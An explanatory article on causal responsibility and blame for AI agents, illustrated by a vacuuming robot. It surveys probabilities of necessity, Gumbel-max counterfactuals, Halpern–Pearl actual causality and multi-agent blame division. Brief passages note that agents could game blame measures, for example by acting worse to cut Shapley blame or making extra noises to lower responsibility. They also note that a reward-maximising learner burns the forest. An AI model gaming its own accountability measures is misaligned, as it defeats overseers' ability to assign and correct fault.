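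Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, which here is the probability that vacuuming would have woken the owner, given that the robot stayed in its dock and the owner slept on. In the example it's 0.7, the chance of light sleep, because the owner's sleeping on rules out a truck. Necessity is the better measure for judging a complaint about something that happened, and sufficiency is better for deciding whether to start vacuuming beside someone who is asleep. Like the simple test of what made a difference, necessity can miss a cause when either of two noises would have been enough to wake the owner.

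Neither probability necessarily applies tomorrow. Tian and Pearl point out that using them to choose future actions requires background factors to stay constant, which is a reasonable assumption for a patient's genes but less so for an economy. If trucks come at random, the robot should go back to 0.1 for the next day off. If the truck might belong to a neighbour who has just started an early shift, the robot should keep part of the increase.

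### Why experiments can't settle it

The robot could get its probabilities by experimenting, for instance by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to vacuum. It would learn how often the owner wakes when it vacuums and when it doesn't, but not which equations produced those results, and the counterfactual depends on the equations.

Suppose the experiment finds that the owner wakes on half the mornings with vacuuming and half the mornings without. Let X be 1 if the robot vacuums, Y be 1 if the owner wakes, and U be a background factor that is 0 or 1 with equal chances, like a fair coin. The following two models both fit:

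- Y = U. The owner has a bad night half the time and wakes early whatever the robot does.
- Y = X xor U, which means that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. On half the nights the noise wakes the owner, and on the other half the silence does, perhaps because they're used to sleeping beside a busy road.

Suppose the robot vacuumed and the owner woke. In the model Y = U, U must have been 1, so the owner would have woken anyway and the probability of necessity is 0. In the model Y = X xor U, U must have been 0, so the owner would have stayed asleep if the robot hadn't vacuumed, and the probability is 1. Yet both models predict the same results for every experiment on X. If some nights follow one equation and some the other, the probability of necessity can take any value between 0 and 1.

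More data won't help, because nobody can make the missing observation. As Pearl says, we can't take people who have had a drug and run the experiment on them again without it. The robot likewise sees each morning only once, either with the vacuum or without it.

Vlontzos and colleagues give a less extreme example about a risk factor for a disease. In one population, half the people fall ill only if exposed, a sixth fall ill either way, a sixth never fall ill, and a sixth fall ill only if not exposed. In another, the first three groups each make up a third and the last group is empty. In both populations, exposing everyone would make two thirds of them ill, and exposing nobody would make one third ill. But the probability of necessity for someone who was exposed and fell ill is 0.75 in the four-group population and 0.5 in the three-group one. No experiment on exposure can rule out the four-group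 model, but an epidemiologist who is sure that the exposure never protects anyone can reject it.

### Bounds from data

Data can still narrow the range, even if the robot knows nothing about the equations. Tian and Pearl worked out how far, by searching for the lowest and highest probabilities of necessity that the data allow. If the robot has both a log of ordinary mornings and the results of an experiment, the bounds are

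(P(y) − P(y | do(x′))) / P(x, y) ≤ PN ≤ (P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)) / P(x, y)

with 0 in place of a negative lower bound and 1 in place of an upper bound above 1. These are the best possible bounds without further assumptions.

The 100-day log from the household model shows how the bounds work. The owner woke on 55 days, and the robot had vacuumed on 45 of those. An experiment would show that without any vacuuming the owner would still wake on 50 days in 100. Vacuuming therefore adds 5 wakings overall, so it must have caused at least 5 of the 45 wakings on days when it ran, and the lower bound is 5/45, or 0.11. Without vacuuming, the owner would not wake on the other 50 days. The log already contains 40 days when the robot didn't vacuum and the owner didn't wake. That leaves at most 10 of the 45 days on which the owner would not have woken without vacuuming, so the upper bound is 10/45,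 or 0.22.

The true probability of necessity is 0.11, because the alarm would have woken the owner anyway on 40 of those 45 days. A robot that used only the log and compared the waking rates of 90 and 20 percent would have estimated 0.78. For a complaint about a day off, the robot should use only days off, which gives a probability of 1.

The robot can calculate the probability of necessity exactly if it assumes monotonicity, which here means that vacuuming never prevents a waking that would otherwise have happened. The probability then equals its lower bound. The assumption rules out an owner who needs noise to sleep, and therefore also rules out the model Y = X xor U. It seems safe for most adults, although some parents run a vacuum cleaner to get a baby to sleep.

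The calculation is simpler without confounding, meaning that nothing influences both the robot's decision to vacuum and the owner's sleep. The lower bound is then 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is the chance of waking with vacuuming divided by the chance without it. In the truck example this is 1 − 0.1/0.73, or 0.863 again. Without monotonicity the probability could be anything from 0.863 to 1. It would be 1 if the vacuum drowned out the trucks, so that no truck woke the owner during vacuuming. Courts have often required a relative risk above 2 to hold a defendant responsible. According to Tian and Pearl, this rule is cautious, because a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above one half if there is no confounding.

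If there may be confounding, neither the log nor the experiment gives any bounds on the probability of necessity on its own, even with monotonicity. Tian and Pearl show how combining them can help, using an invented lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a drug and died. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people who were given the drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who weren't. Outside the experiment, 2 of every 1,000 people who chose the drug died, against 28 of every 1,000 who didn't. From the experiment alone, the probability of necessity would appear to be 0.125, but the combined data show that it is exactly 1. If nobody took the drug, 14 of every 1,000 people in the population would die. Half the population chose not to take it, and their deaths already account for all 14, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it.

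Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and they set sampling error aside. But if the experiment's untreated group had one more death per 1,000, the lower bound would fall from 1 to 0, and we could conclude nothing about Mr A from the data. Because the harm is rare among people who chose the drug, a tiny error in a death rate causes a huge error in the bound. A robot whose noise seldom wakes anyone would have the same problem.

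*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends these bounds to causes and effects with more than two values, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows them when researchers know part of the causal structure.

### Sequences of actions

A robot's morning is a series of actions, and each one affects what can happen next. Researchers often model this as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. To treat it as a structural causal model, they add a background factor at every step:

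next state = f(state, action, U)

The robot can then use its log to infer U at each step, change one or more actions and replay the morning. If it changes only its fourth action, the first three steps come out the same.

The difficulty is that a step usually has more than two possible results, and monotonicity as Tian and Pearl define it covers only two. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, illustrate the problem with four outcomes, called A to D here:

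| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose B happened, and we want to know what would have happened under the alternative. One possible mechanism lays the outcomes end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, each as long as its probability, and the outcome is the segment that contains a random point U. Since B happened, U lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, A has no length and B runs from 0 to 0.25, so the same U falls in whichever outcome comes after B. That is C if the order is A, B, C, D, and D if the order is A, B, D, C. Both orders give the probabilities in the table, so we could not tell them apart from any amount of data.

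The answer C is also strange, because the alternative makes C less likely and leaves B as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such cases with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, the observed outcome can change to another only if the alternative action multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Here B could have changed to D, whose probability rises by a factor of 2.5, but not to A or C. With only two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

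Stability doesn't determine how likely the change to D is, so Oberst and Sontag choose a particular mechanism, the Gumbel-max model. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail to the right, and the outcome with the highest score happens. This model reproduces any set of probabilities exactly and satisfies stability. For abduction, the robot draws many sets of random numbers and keeps those that give B the highest score. It then recalculates the scores using the alternative's probabilities and the same random numbers. In the example, B would have happened anyway about 77 percent of the time, and D would have replaced it in the other 23 percent.

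The assumption therefore gives the robot a single answer where the data allow many, and the robot can calculate that answer quickly from any model with a finite number of states. Other papers use the assumption for these reasons. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) uses it to find alternative sequences of actions, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses it to assign responsibility among several agents, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses it to work out what a language model would have written if the model had been changed.

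Oberst and Sontag tested it on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They recorded 1,000 patients under a good treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, and trained a new policy on the remaining data. The new policy was worse than the old one, but two standard evaluation methods and the counterfactual method all rated it better. The counterfactual method also predicted an outcome for each patient, which the researchers could check against the patient's full record. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the method, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, so it predicted a quick discharge.

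Replaying an episode can't correct a model that leaves out an important variable, though it can help a person notice the omission. If the model doesn't include whether the owner is asleep, for example, the robot would conclude with high confidence that vacuuming bothered nobody.

### Objections to the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish their mechanism from others that give the same probabilities. They left open whether any other mechanism satisfies stability in general. Haugh and Singal later found other mechanisms that do, and object to choosing one without a reason. In the example with four outcomes, under stability alone, the chance that B would have happened anyway could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The 77 percent figure comes entirely from the choice of the Gumbel distribution.

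Haugh and Singal also doubt that stability is always the right condition. In their example, a patient's outcome can be bad, better or best, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Suppose a patient had the "better" outcome without treatment, and doctors know that the treatment never harms anyone. This patient could not have had a bad outcome with treatment, but stability allows it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" and leaves that of "bad" the same. Haugh and Singal recommend adding what experts know about the particular case as a constraint, and then calculating the whole range of remaining answers.

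Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, accept that someone has to choose a mechanism and propose choosing it for a measurable purpose. They define a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max and train it to do well on a chosen measure, such as giving less variable estimates of a treatment's effect. They prove that Gumbel-max doesn't keep outcomes the same as often as possible when the action changes. In the example, another mechanism would keep B every time. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no single mechanism can do this for every pair of actions. Their approach makes sense for estimating averages, because any mechanism that fits the probabilities gives the right answer with enough samples, and a less variable one needs fewer. It is harder to defend for a complaint about one morning, since a mechanism chosen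 to do well on a measure is no more likely to be the true one.

Vlontzos and colleagues prefer to start from knowledge of the subject. They ask an analyst to rank the actions and outcomes, then require that an action that makes higher outcomes more likely never lowers the outcome in an individual case. This extends monotonicity to variables with more than two values. The requirement would suit noise and sleep, since more noise never improves sleep, but it doesn't work if the outcomes have no natural order.

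Much of this dispute doesn't matter for the complaint about being woken, which has only two outcomes. Lorberbom and colleagues note that Gumbel-max agrees with monotonicity in that case, and in the truck example it gives 0.863, as the other methods do. The choice of mechanism matters when the robot has to distinguish more than two outcomes, for example an owner who sleeps on, one who wakes and dozes off again, and one who gets up angry.

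### Allowing for every model that fits

A more cautious robot can calculate with all the models that fit the data instead of choosing one. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of every step. Earlier methods had to solve an optimization problem that grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. The formulas made the calculation 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max, which relies on random sampling.

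Lally and colleagues keep stability and add a second condition, which they also call monotonicity, though it differs from Tian and Pearl's. If an outcome happened, it can't be less likely in the imagined case than it normally would be under the alternative action. If an outcome could have happened but didn't, it can't be more likely. Gumbel-max breaks this rule in one of their small examples, where it raises the probability of an outcome that could have happened but didn't from 0.6 to 0.65. In the example with outcomes A to D, their formulas put the chance that B would have happened anyway between 50 and 100 percent. The added condition can't be tested, like the others, but users can switch it off.

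The ranges are less informative when the world is more random. In a simulated grid, the average range was 0.08 wide when moves usually went as planned and 0.55 wide when they often went wrong. With a range that wide, most questions about a single step can't be answered.

Lally and colleagues then looked for policies that would have done well even under the least favourable model that fits. Over 100 recorded episodes on the more random grid, their policies scored an average of −81 in the worst case, against −230 for policies based on Gumbel-max. Their policies also did better in the worst case in the other four environments, as expected, because their method maximizes the worst case and Gumbel-max doesn't. On some episodes the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. Still, the comparison shows how much a robot can lose if it relies on one mechanism that is wrong.

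All this assumes that the robot knows the probabilities of each step, but it would have to estimate them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, also allow for errors in the estimates. They search for the smallest number of changed actions that would have given a good enough result on average, whichever model is true. In one episode on the grid, the agent ended up in a fire. If it had changed one action and turned back towards the start, it would usually have avoided the fire but never reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal more than 60 percent of the time. Gumbel-max often underestimated how many changes an agent needed.

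A robot that has received a complaint faces much the same question. It might have avoided waking the owner with one change, staying in its dock, but it might have needed two or three changes to get the carpet clean as well. This caution requires a lot of data. With 10,000 recorded episodes on the more predictable grid, the guaranteed average score for a good policy was 183, compared with 249 for a robot that knew the exact probabilities. With a million episodes, the guaranteed score was 241. At one episode each morning, 10,000 episodes would take about 27 years, so a household robot would have to learn from many homes at once or start with substantial knowledge about noise and sleep.

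## Deciding how much of the blame is the robot's

Suppose the household has two robots, A and B. Both start vacuuming at 6:30 on a day off, and either one is loud enough to wake the owner, so W = A or B. If A had stayed in its dock, B would still have woken the owner, and vice versa. The probability of necessity is therefore 0 for each robot. If each robot relied on that figure alone, it would assign itself none of the blame for the complaint, and both would vacuum at 6:30 again on the next day off.

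### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Each robot needs to know whether its behavior was an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about this particular outcome. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of actual cause in 2001. Under their definition, we still consider what would have happened without the event, but we can do so in a slightly altered situation where other possible causes no longer hide the event's effect.

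Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out the definition in three clauses, of which the second has two parts. To apply it, we divide the model's variables into those on the path from the action to the outcome and those off the path. The action is an actual cause of the outcome if:

- AC1: The action and the outcome both happened.
- AC2(a): For some setting of the off-path variables, the outcome would not have happened if the action had been different.
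- AC2(b): With the same off-path setting and the actual action, the outcome would still have happened, even if we return any of the on-path variables to their actual values.
- AC3: The cause contains nothing superfluous. Vacuuming while playing a tune isn't the cause if vacuuming alone satisfies the other clauses.

To test robot A, we put B off the path and imagine that it stayed in its dock. The owner would then have slept if A had also stayed in its dock, which satisfies AC2(a). The owner would have woken if A had vacuumed, which satisfies AC2(b). So A is an actual cause, and by the same argument B is too.

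AC2(b) becomes important when one robot wakes the owner before the other can. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Similarly, suppose A wakes the owner at 6:30 and B starts vacuuming at 6:35, when the owner is already up. We add one variable for whether A's noise wakes the owner and another for whether B's does. B's noise wakes the owner only if B vacuums and A hasn't already woken them.

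To test B, we imagine that A stayed in its dock. The owner would then have slept if B had also stayed docked, so B passes AC2(a). But under AC2(b), we can return "B's noise wakes the owner" to its actual value, false, and then the owner sleeps even though B vacuums. B therefore fails the test, and only A is a cause. Without the two extra variables, the model would again be W = A or B, and both robots would count as causes.

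### Disputed verdicts

Critics soon found cases where the definition gives strange answers, and Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern then proposed a simpler version that lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Since B did vacuum, we can no longer imagine it in its dock while we test A. Under this version, neither robot is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. A robot learning from a complaint should therefore count parts of causes too.

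An example about pollution shows why Halpern wanted to restrict the imagined situations. One company dumps 100 kilograms of a pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the older versions, the second company is a cause only if the first could have dumped somewhere between 21 and 79 kilograms. In the household, the quieter robot would likewise be a cause only if the louder one had a low-power setting that nobody used. Under the 2015 version, only the first company is a cause, though Halpern notes that in law, one would usually want to count the second as a contributor.

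The 2015 version also has difficult cases. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there and will make the bodyguard look good. All three versions count the bodyguard as a cause of the victim's survival, because the victim needed the antidote once the poison was in the cup. By the same reasoning, if a robot shuts the bedroom door and then vacuums only because the door is shut, it would be a cause of the owner's undisturbed sleep.

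In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) had already suggested correcting such verdicts by adding information about what normally happens. We then ignore imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as one where the assassin uses poison without the antidote. This gives the expected answer, but somebody has to tell the robot what is normal in this household.

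The choice of variables can also change the verdict without changing any prediction. Suppose both robots start at 6:30 again, and we add a variable S for "B is the only robot making noise". We can then write W = A or S, which gives the same result as W = A or B in every case. S is false on this morning because A is vacuuming too. If we hold S at false and put A in its dock, the owner sleeps, so A is a cause under all three versions of the definition. Putting B in its dock changes nothing, so B isn't even part of a cause under any of them.

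Halpern, who gives this example with a lightning strike and a dropped match, thinks the result is reasonable because a model with such a variable is one in which we care whether A in particular was responsible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) argues more generally that the definition rightly shifts the dispute to which model better describes the world, which people can debate as they do in court. This works if someone argues the other side, but if B's manufacturer supplies the only model, it could clear its own robot by adding one variable. A robot could guard against this by checking whether the verdict changes when it rewrites the equations in an equivalent form.

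### The cost of finding causes

Even with an agreed model, finding causes can take a long time. To test one action under the 2015 version, a robot may have to try every combination of variables it could hold fixed. With ten yes-or-no variables, including the action and the outcome, there are 256 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. With fifty there are about 281 trillion. Halpern proved that testing one action this way is NP-complete, which means it is one of a large family of equally hard problems, and the known methods for solving them can take exponentially long. The original definition is even harder to test when variables can have more than two values.

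A small model avoids the difficulty. Araujo, Holthaus and colleagues applied the definition to Kaspar, a humanoid robot that plays games with autistic children, in *Kaspar Causally Explains*. A child shows Kaspar a picture of an animal, and Kaspar explains why it can't see the picture, for example because the picture is too far away or Kaspar is blindfolded. One hand-written model with ten variables covers four games. An operator enters what has happened, and the program finds the causes with fixed rules instead of a search. If Kaspar is asleep and the picture is also too far away, each is a cause, as with the two vacuuming robots, but Kaspar mentions only the one that experts ranked higher.

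Twenty adults from the researchers' universities watched 16 videos of these explanations and rated them above neutral on all eight measures, including accuracy and usefulness. Kaspar did not change its behaviour in response to the causes it found, so the study tests only the explanations. For larger problems with several agents, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) proposes Monte Carlo tree search, which uses sampling to explore the more promising changes first.

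### Degree of responsibility

The definition says that both robots caused the waking, but not how much difference either one made. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent's action. If the action wasn't a cause, its responsibility is 0. For robot A, the only change needed is putting B in its dock, so A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2. With ten robots, each would have a responsibility of 1/10. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1. If the result is 11 to 0, each has 1/6, because five others would have to switch before one more vote could change the winner.

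These numbers need not add up to 1. The six voters who won the close election each have a responsibility of 1, for a total of 6. If two quiet robots can wake the owner only by running together, either could have prevented it alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. A robot with a responsibility of 1/2 therefore can't assume that someone else has the other half. The number also falls as more robots join in. If a third loud robot starts at 6:30, each robot's responsibility drops to 1/3, although the owner still wakes up.

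In a given case, a robot's degree of responsibility can be as open to dispute as whether it was a cause at all. When A woke the owner at 6:30 and B started at 6:35, A's responsibility is 1 if we hold "B's noise wakes the owner" at false, which means imagining B vacuuming beside a sleeping owner without waking them. Chockler and Halpern say we might want to exclude such unreasonable situations, and then A's responsibility is 1/2.

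### "You should have known"

Responsibility depends on what actually happened, including facts that the agent couldn't have known. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility the agent should have expected, given what it believed before it acted:

blame = Σ P(s) × responsibility in s

The sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought his own rifle was as likely as any other to hold the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10.

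Now suppose that a single robot puts the chance that someone is asleep nearby at 0.1, and that its motor would certainly wake a sleeper. Its responsibility would be 1 if someone is asleep and 0 if nobody is, so its blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If it had looked into the bedroom first, it would have seen a shape under the duvet and raised the chance to 0.9, and its blame under that belief would be 0.9. After the complaint, the robot knows that someone was asleep, and its blame under that belief is 1.

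An owner who says "you should have known" is asking the robot to use the 0.9. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so the blame is 0 by the doctor's own beliefs. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, which would make the blame high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and the lawyer has to persuade the court to use the beliefs the doctor should have had.

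A robot could decide by working out whether looking first would have been worth the effort. Suppose again that a clean carpet earns 5 points and waking somebody loses 20. If the robot vacuums without looking, it has a 0.1 chance of waking somebody and can expect 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3 points. Suppose a look would show signs of a sleeper on one morning in nine, raising that chance to 0.9, and an empty bed on the other eight. The robot would then vacuum only on those eight mornings and average 5 × 8/9 ≈ 4.4 points. Looking would therefore gain it 1.4 points on average, and if the effort of looking takes away less than that, the owner is right that the robot should have known.

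The robot can use the same calculation to work out what it did wrong. Given a 0.1 chance that someone was asleep, vacuuming was a sensible choice, and its mistake was failing to look first. It should keep vacuuming in the morning but check beforehand whether anyone is asleep. If the owner has forbidden it to enter the bedroom and it has no other way to check, 0.1 is the fairer figure.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argue for a stricter view, that an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it could have prevented it and knew how. Suppose a robot has to clean one of two bedrooms, can't tell which one somebody is asleep in, and wakes the person. On this view it isn't to blame, because it didn't know which choice would have let the person sleep. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives it a blame of 0.5 if it thinks both rooms are equally likely to be occupied. If the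 robot could have listened at the doors first, it did know how to avoid waking the person, and the two views differ less.

### The cost of the alternative

Neither responsibility nor the degree of blame considers what the better action would have cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob could certainly have prevented Tom's death, but people don't usually blame someone for refusing to die. Their degree of blameworthiness for an action a, compared with an alternative a′, is

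blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of a′)/N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the bad outcome was under a than under a′, or 0 if it was no more likely. The extra cost is 0 if the cost of a′ is no higher than that of a. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less the costs matter. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative.

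Suppose guests are coming at eight and the robot vacuums at 6:30, believing that this has a 0.9 chance of waking the owner. It could have waited until ten, which would have left the carpet dirty for the guests. It could also have used a slower, quieter mode. With invented costs, the formula gives these results:

| Alternative | Chance of waking the owner | Extra cost | Blameworthiness if N = 10 | Blameworthiness if N = 100 |
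|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until ten | 0 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Use the quiet mode | 0.2 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

This helps the robot learn from a complaint, because the alternative with the highest figure is a natural candidate for what it should have done. However, that alternative is the quiet mode if N is 10 and waiting if N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the right N depends on the situation and is partly subjective. The robot would have to learn it from the owner, for instance by seeing whether the owner accepts the guests as an excuse.

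The paper also defines intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted if its action made no difference to that outcome. The robot would have vacuumed even if the vacuuming had no effect on the owner's sleep, so it didn't intend to wake the owner. It can still be blameworthy, since blameworthiness doesn't depend on intention.

### When several agents are to blame

The problem of the two robots comes up again with blameworthiness. If A is 95 percent sure that B will wake the owner anyway, A's vacuuming raises the chance of waking by only 0.05, and the same is true for B, so each robot has almost no blameworthiness. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if 10 or more of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die.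 Every fisherman was right about the others and has a blameworthiness near 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group first. They estimate how much less likely the harm would have been if its members had coordinated, then reduce the blame according to how difficult coordinating would have been. Two robots on the same home network could have agreed on a starting time with almost no effort, so the pair's blameworthiness is near 1. If they had no way to communicate, it would be close to 0.

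Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Each agent's share is the average amount by which the group's blameworthiness rises when that agent joins, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. A adds 0.05 if it joins first, because it could have done little alone, and 0.95 if it joins second. Its share is the average, 0.5, and B gets the same. The cost of coordination is hard to estimate. They concede that a full model of how groups come to cooperate may be impossible to build, so they assign the costs directly.

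Their method covers one action per agent. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider teams that act over many steps. They divide up the team's shortfall, which is the difference between the best average score the team could have reached and the score its policies actually get. They would like a method to have these properties, among others:

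- Efficiency: the blame adds up to the whole shortfall.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally to the shortfall get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent gets no blame if changing its policy would never help, whichever other agents also changed theirs.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that makes the team do as well or better, while the others keep theirs.

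They prove that no method can have all four, and the two robots show why. Suppose the team scores 1 if the owner sleeps and 0 otherwise. If both robots vacuum at 6:30, the shortfall is 1, and by efficiency and symmetry each gets a blame of 1/2. If A stays quiet and B vacuums, the owner still wakes, but nothing A could change would help, so by invariance A gets 0. Now let A switch from staying quiet to vacuuming while B still vacuums. The team still scores 0, so by performance monotonicity A's blame can't rise, but efficiency and symmetry require it to rise from 0 to 1/2.

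Something has to be given up, and the common methods make different choices. Applied to the two robots when both vacuum, they give these results:

| Method | How it assigns blame | Blame for each robot |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | How much the team would gain if this agent alone changed | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | As much as possible, without giving any group more than it could have put right alone | 0 |
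| Shapley value | The agent's average contribution over every order of joining | 1/2 |
| Average participation | For each group, splits what it could have put right among the members who matter, then averages over all groups | 1/6 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose the last method. It assigns only a third of the total blame here, in exchange for satisfying a weaker form of performance monotonicity that the Shapley value does not satisfy.

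In one of their simulations, an agent can override another agent's mistakes but is penalized for doing so. The agent should get the least blame when it correctly understands how the other behaves and responds as well as it can. This was true with marginal contribution and average participation but not with the Shapley value, so an agent that wanted to reduce its Shapley blame would have a reason to act worse. In another simulation, the team could improve only if at least two of its four agents changed their behavior. Marginal contribution assigned no blame to any of them, and the same result would leave both vacuuming robots with no reason to change. For a household that wants quiet mornings, this seems a more serious fault than the Shapley value's.

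Often nobody knows the agents' policies exactly. Triantafyllou and colleagues add a rule that uncertainty about the policies may never increase an agent's blame. The rule is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A method that never blames anyone would satisfy the rule but teach the agents nothing. In the experiments, methods that assigned more blame were usually less reliable when the policies were uncertain.

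All of this concerns a team's average performance, but a complaint is usually about a single event. The same three researchers return to single events in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They object that the Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't fully consider why an agent acted as it did. The assassin, for example, would not have used poison without first seeing the antidote. Their definition includes what each agent knew at every step.

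They compared the definitions on simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, with 12 actions in total. In most games, at least two actions failed their requirements under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, and at least three failed under the simple test of what made a difference. Correcting for this and a related fault changed the agents' total responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method. Their methods also close a loophole in the formula 1/(k + 1), under which a robot could lower its responsibility by making three loud noises instead of one, because more of its actions would need to change.

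### A learner that avoids being the cause

Suppose robot B vacuums at 6:30 whatever A does. If A loses points whenever the owner wakes, regardless of the cause, and gains points for a clean carpet, it has no reason to stay in its dock. The owner will wake anyway, and by staying docked A would miss the points for the carpet. *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) presents a learner meant to behave better in this kind of situation.

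The test is an invented dilemma. Albert is camping in a dry forest and can choose a safe site, worth 10 points, or an unsafe one, worth 20 because it is easier to reach. A campfire at the unsafe site will burn down the forest, which loses him 100 points. But a pyromaniac in the forest will burn it down sooner or later anyway. Albert ends up with −90 points if he camps safely and −80 if he doesn't, so an agent that maximizes its reward will learn to burn down the forest.

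Herlau's method keeps the rewards for camping but changes the penalty for the fire. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a structural causal model in which the forest burns if Albert camps unsafely or the pyromaniac starts a fire. The designer also specifies how events in the simulation set the model's variables.
2. Whenever the forest burns, the algorithm finds all the actual causes with the original Halpern–Pearl definition.
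3. It calculates how much the agent is to blame for each cause.
4. It multiplies the penalty of 100 by the highest of these blame values, and the agent learns from the result by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action.

For this purpose, blame measures how far the agent brought the cause forward in time:

blame = 1 − T/T⁺

T is the estimated number of steps until the cause occurs, given the agent's action. T⁺ is the estimate if the agent had tried to delay the cause as long as possible. If Albert could have put off the unsafe campfire for 20 steps but lights it after one, his blame for it is 0.95. The algorithm stores the longest delay from earlier steps, so he can't erase the blame by behaving well after the damage is done. But if he gets back to a state where the danger is remote, the blame disappears. Herlau explains that a driver who is usually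 reckless shouldn't be blamed for an accident on a day they drove carefully.

Herlau uses time because probabilities would be misleading. An episode ends when the forest burns, so if Albert burns it first, the pyromaniac never gets the chance. Probabilities alone would make it seem that Albert controls the pyromaniac, and the algorithm might blame him for a fire he couldn't have prevented.

In the experiment, the pyromaniac had a 10 percent chance of setting the fire at each step. Herlau trained 50 agents with the new method and 50 with ordinary Q-learning, then tested each for 100 episodes. Albert's actions always worked in one version and worked 70 percent of the time in the other. (The paper describes this probability the other way round, but an agent whose actions never worked couldn't have scored −80.)

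| | Actions always work | Actions work 70 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, ordinary Q-learning | −80.0 | −82.3 |
| Average score, Herlau's method | −90.0 | −90.6 |
| Blame for the unsafe campfire | 0.989 | 0.741 |
| Blame for the pyromaniac's fire | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The scores include the full penalty for the fire, so a lower score indicates success. The ordinary Q-learning agents learned to burn down the forest, while Herlau's agents learned to camp safely and correctly treated the pyromaniac as outside their control.

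Subtracting blame from the reward makes the agent prefer safe camping. When actions always work, unsafe camping earns 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 points during learning, and safe camping earns 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. The blame is a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh, although Herlau describes the method as learning under the constraint that the agent should not cause harm. If the unsafe site were worth more than about 109 points, the agent would choose it and burn down the forest.

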